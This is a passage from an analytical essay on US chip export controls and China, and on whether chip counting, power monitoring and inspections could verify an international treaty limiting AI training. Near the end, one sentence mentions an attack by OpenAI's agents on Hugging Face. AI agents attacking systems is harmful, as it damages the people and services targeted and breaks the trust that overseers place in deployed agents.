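LineShine gives a first indication of what China can make. Global Times claims that LineShine's processors contain the country's first domestically developed HBM. The machine has 13,789,440 cores, with 304 in each processor, which makes 45,360 processors. Each processor has 32 gigabytes of HBM, for a total of about 1.45 million gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so that is enough for about 18,000 H100s, or 0.7% of the official total. China may have made much more HBM than this machine uses, and nobody has publicly confirmed where LineShine's HBM came from.

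The memory's quality appears mixed. Maruccia reports that the 32 gigabytes come from eight stacks, so each holds 4 gigabytes, a quarter as much as an H100 stack. But the memory is fast, rated at up to 4 terabytes per second for each processor. Building larger stacks may be difficult without foreign help because, according to Money.bg, the logic parts of the most advanced HBM practically require EUV machines.

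### Did the controls cause the secrecy?

Critics of the controls can argue that Chinese factories would have kept buying foreign equipment if Washington had let them. Once they could no longer buy it, they had to rely on Chinese suppliers, which then hid their work to obtain restricted parts and avoid being listed.

The claim about buying is well supported. TecnoAndroid reports that SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC bought ASML machines for as long as they could and have enough for about three years. It argues that SMIC would never have risked spoiling its output with unproven Chinese machines if it could have ordered more from ASML. The controls therefore gave Chinese toolmakers a large customer they had been unable to win on merit.

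China's ambition to be self-sufficient predates the controls. Beijing announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, seven years before the broad chip controls of October 2022. Reuters dates the recruitment drive for foreign-based chip specialists to 2019, with signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000), and describes the prototype as the result of a six-year effort. The project therefore also predates the controls, but it does not predate American pressure, because Washington began urging the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. The controls probably made the Chinese government spend more and move faster towards a goal it already had.

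Whether the controls made chipmaking and supercomputing more secret depends on the case. The Top500 withdrawal is good evidence that they did, because the same community had published its results for years, centres in other countries kept doing so, and several people connect the change to US action. The use of intermediaries to buy restricted parts is another fairly direct effect, since a buyer has little need to conceal its purchases through another company when anyone may sell to it.

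The false names in Shenzhen are weaker evidence, because a project that copied ASML's machines would have had reason to hide its staff from ASML's lawyers even without export controls. ASML's former employees remain bound by confidentiality clauses, and in 2019 the company won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. Aishengna was founded after the controls began, so there is no earlier period to compare it with.

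Comparing a company's patent counts before and after it joins the Entity List may not show whether listing stimulates research. Patents are public, so a company that becomes more secretive may apply for fewer even as it invents more. Suppose a listed toolmaker raised its output from 100 inventions a year to 150, but patented only half of them instead of 80%. Its patents would fall from 80 to 75. Patent counts could also overstate the increase in research in a field where the government rewards patents. A team led by Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months while the Shenzhen laboratory was keeping its own work secret.

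### Is slower progress worth the loss of sight?

A supporter of the controls could accept all this and still consider them a success. Their purpose is to limit China's computing power, and a hidden programme that produces too few chips leaves China with less of it than open purchases of good ones would. Reuters' sources on the prototype said the restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. Secrecy also hampers the work. Engineers who may not know what other teams are doing can repeat their mistakes, and a buyer that depends on second-hand parts cannot call the manufacturer when one fails.

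This reply is strong while the delay lasts. It weakens if China succeeds, because the United States would then face a competitor that no longer needs its technology and has learned to conceal its capacity. American officials would have lost both the power to withhold supplies and the sales records that show who is buying.

Officials also make poorer decisions when they lack information. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that he feared one of its EUV machines had reached China, according to Business Standard's *Trump team questions ASML over fears banned EUV chip machine reached China*. ASML denied it. The machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant attention from ASML's staff, and *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some in the industry ridiculed the idea. Other US officials said they had evidence that ASML had shipped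 parts for EUV machines to China, but they declined to show it. ASML denied that too. The company could not prove that no machine was in China, and Business Standard warns that the dispute could further strain US-EU relations.

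## Would these controls help or hinder an agreement to limit AI development?

In June 2026, American officials feared that an EUV machine had reached China, and ASML could not prove that none had. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because each would want evidence that the others were not secretly training forbidden models. No government has signed such an agreement. Researchers who have drafted one mostly base it on chips, which come from a few factories and are much harder to copy than algorithms or data.

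Supporters of the export controls can therefore see them as an early version of the system that an agreement would need. Critics reply that, because of the controls, China is learning to make and hide the chips that inspectors would have to count.

### Two plans that depend on chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty in 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of clusters more powerful than 16 H100s would have to declare them and keep them in monitored facilities.

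Owners of clusters below the declaration limit could hardly carry out a banned run. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed perform 16 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁵, operations per second, so they would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

An international technical body would check the declarations, and members would add what their own intelligence services learned. Members would also monitor chip factories and withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states outside the coalition. An outsider that pursued dangerous AI anyway would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

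In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely less on a treaty. They expect great powers to deter one another through what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that seemed close to dominance through AI would risk sabotage of its data centres. Their plan also uses chip controls to keep powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states. Sellers and owners would report where each high-end chip went, governments would carry out inspections, and suspect buyers would get no chips.

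The US rules already contain parts of both schemes, such as licences for reexports, monthly supplier reports and checks on tenants. But they collect little information about chips inside the United States. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept a treaty that counted only China's chips. Washington would therefore have to register its own chips and let someone else verify the register, and export controls do nothing to prepare American companies for that.

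### Can anyone count the chips?

The prospects for tracking new chips are good. Most of the best accelerators come from TSMC, and inspectors at a handful of foundries and packaging plants could record each one. China's factories are a growing exception, and inspectors could count their output only with Beijing's consent.

Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Even if inspectors verify every chip that a state declares, the state may have others:

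largest possible undeclared stock = highest plausible total − verified declared stock

Suppose China declared 3.6 million H100-equivalents, which is IFP's estimate for chips inside the country, and inspectors found them all. The table shows how many more could exist if IFP's estimate were too low. The calculation uses 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

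| Error in the estimate | Possible undeclared H100-equivalents | Power they would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36,000 | 50 megawatts |
| 5% | 180,000 | 250 megawatts |
| 25% | 900,000 | 1,260 megawatts |

DePue's group thinks Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on about 4,500 Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 15,000 H100s. An error of 1% in the estimate of China's total chip stock could hide two clusters of that size, and existing estimates differ by far more: the Chinese ministry's total is about 28% below IFP's. Declarations could therefore show how China was using the chips it declared, but not that it had no others.

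Export controls have improved some of these records and made others less reliable. Foundries and suppliers now report sales data that nobody used to collect. But smugglers falsify a chip's destination in its paperwork because the true one is illegal. Estimates of smuggling already differ widely, which would make any count of chips uncertain too. If Chinese companies had been free to buy the same chips openly, Nvidia's sales records would be a much better starting point for a treaty.

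A freeze would also keep old errors important. While China's total more than doubles each year, 180,000 missing chips soon become a small share of it. If an agreement stopped that growth, they would remain 5% of the total until they wore out. If 10% failed each year and none were replaced, 59% would still work after five years.

### How would inspectors find an undeclared data centre?

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Methods such as satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers don't need the suspected state's permission. Others depend on inspections or on features built into the chips.

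These methods work best in combination. Sales and production records can reveal that chips are missing, but seldom where they went. Electricity use narrows the search, because 36,000 H100s would draw as much power as a fair-sized factory. Satellite images can then show whether a site has the substations and cooling equipment of a data centre. Neither electricity use nor satellite images can reliably distinguish AI training from ordinary cloud computing, so inspectors would also need the right to visit sites. Location verification could help locate chips that support it.

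Intelligence services may learn of a project from its purchases or communications, and its staff know what they are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification, three based on the chips or on devices attached to them and three on personnel, including protected channels for whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with considerable redundancy, though engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

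How long might a secret project last? Assume that chip records, power data and satellite images each have a 10% chance of exposing it within a year, that intelligence and insiders together have a 15% chance, and that these chances are independent. The combined chance is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 38% a year

The project would then have an even chance of surviving for about 17 months. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has run such a verification system. If the methods all depended on the same clue, the combined chance of detection would be lower.

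A state could do a lot of AI training in seventeen months. Running at 40% of their rated speed, the 36,000 H100s from the table's first row would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under a day. In 90 days they would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶, or 110 times the limit, with only an 11% chance of exposure. A system that could probably catch a permanent secret programme might therefore miss a single large training run. One run might not give a state a decisive advantage, because developers usually need many experiments and repeated attempts, and each adds to the risk of exposure. Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous research as well as training, partly because better algorithms could make a small hidden cluster more useful.

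The controls have given Chinese organisations practice in the kind of secrecy that inspectors would have to overcome, notably in the Shenzhen lithography project. But that project involved thousands of engineers, and despite tight security, people with knowledge of it spoke to Reuters within a year of the prototype's completion. This supports Baker and colleagues' emphasis on personnel.

### Is access to chips worth trading?

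An agreement could give China licences for advanced chips in return for declarations and limits. This would work only if Chinese negotiators wanted the chips and Washington was willing to supply them.

Chinese companies clearly want H200s, since Alibaba and ByteDance applied for more than a million to use in South-East Asia. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best chip it may buy under licence. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both can be true because Beijing has discouraged purchases at home while Chinese companies have looked for capacity abroad. But Beijing, which would negotiate the treaty, seems to value access to the chips less than the companies do.

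The United States has shown with the affiliates rule that it will make concessions on export controls. But it made that concession in exchange for rare earths, so it can no longer offer it for limits on AI.

President Trump has also objected to sharing the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him in September as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not "open it up". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions with China, but he considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If the controls help maintain that lead, they may make talks easier to start but also remove Washington's reason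 to accept a limit.

Each side would also have to trust the other to keep its part of an agreement. The United States could withdraw a licence with a new rule after a Chinese laboratory had paused its training, and the laboratory could not recover the lost time. Washington, for its part, would worry that China might break the agreement once the chips had been delivered. Small, repeated exchanges would reduce both risks. If the United States licensed 50,000 chips each quarter for as long as inspections continued, neither side would risk more than about three months' worth of chips or restraint. This would require licensing rules that last longer than recent ones have.

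### Could an agreement deny chips to those outside it?

Denying chips would be quite effective against most countries. Malaysia and the Gulf states need American chips, and if a coalition included both the United States and China, a country that stayed out would have almost nowhere to buy modern accelerators.

China would be much harder to isolate if it refused to join. Controls have limited its supply of chips, but it has its own foundries and an established drive for self-sufficiency. The same controls that make small states easier to isolate today could create a second supplier in China. If Chinese accelerators become good enough to export, any coalition would need China's help to deny them to others. This is one reason Scher and colleagues' treaty needs China as a founding member.

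### What have Chinese developers promised?

Chinese companies made safety commitments while the controls were in force. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and other developers. Signatories promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those levels.

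In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of commitments through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. These covered safety testing, data security, transparency and research on the risks of advanced systems.

Such promises show that Chinese companies were willing to endorse common safety standards under pressure, but they are weaker evidence of how the companies behave. In December 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. Neither set of commitments required companies to declare their chips or accept foreign inspectors, so neither tests the kind of cooperation that a limit on computing would need.

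Zhipu's experience also supports the fear that restraint may go unrewarded. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed a safety pledge at the Seoul summit, BIS put the company on the Entity List for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu rejected the allegation. A government could reasonably treat military links as separate from safety promises, but other Chinese developers could see that signing had not protected Zhipu from the controls.

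### What did the two governments agree in September 2026?

Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first round of AI talks on 20 September, during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Days later Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026".

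An incident channel could help if, for instance, AI agents broke into a power company's network and each government suspected the other of an attack. But the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who would answer calls. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, proposed an agenda for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that included common definitions of serious risk, deadlines and duties for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. Bessent expected the governments to compare methods for testing models before release and to discuss human control. Neither agenda included counting chips or capping training runs.

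The exchange was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's *United Daily News*. Three days earlier, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, was still proposing that it cover what developers must do before they release a system. On 4 December, it was still unconfirmed whether officials had met on the 27th. The Korea Times had read the White House's wording as referring to the leaders' own November meeting, so the governments could also claim that this meeting, in Shenzhen, fulfilled the promise.

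### What happened after the remote-access rule?

Washington announced the remote-access rule the day Trump left for Asia, a few days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. Global News reported that China's foreign ministry complained that the rule "runs counter to the common understanding between the two sides". China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but neither government cancelled the meeting.

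The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

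Bessent went further the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. In the Chinese wording, which is broader and vaguer, Xi urged both countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

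A promise about human control requires little of either country. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024, and neither side can readily check what happens inside the other's command system. A limit on training would require each government to give up something valuable and prove that it had done so. The Shenzhen meeting therefore shows that a major new control did not stop the two countries' leaders from making general promises about AI, but it provides no evidence that China would accept inspections. The meeting also left the remote-access rule in place.

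### Did pressure bring China to the table?

Some observers think that the controls gave Beijing a reason to be friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed "to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University doubted that the summit would change the rivalry at all. Both views are consistent with the summit's friendly tone.

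The order of events doesn't show which of them is right. In September the two governments had already announced the November meeting and the next AI exchange, so the remote-access rule caused neither. At most it changed what the leaders said when they met, and there is no published evidence of what they would have said without it.

The September dialogue has several possible causes too. It followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which Bessent mentioned when he described the planned hotline, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong report. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, which gave both governments another reason to keep talking. BIS had also relaxed its policy on H200s in January, after years of restrictions, so supporters of the controls could credit the restrictions for bringing China to the talks, and critics could credit the relaxation.

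American and Chinese officials had held an earlier meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, seven months after BIS tightened its chip rules, but it did not lead to a lasting dialogue. This suggests that the controls alone do not produce cooperation. By the time of the later contact, the incidents of 2026 had occurred, the leaders' personal relationship had changed, and AI systems had become more powerful.

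Offers made in private would be better evidence than the dates of summits. If Chinese negotiators had offered to declare data centres in return for licences, then withdrawn the offer when BIS tightened a rule, the link would be fairly clear. No such offer appears in the published accounts of the talks.
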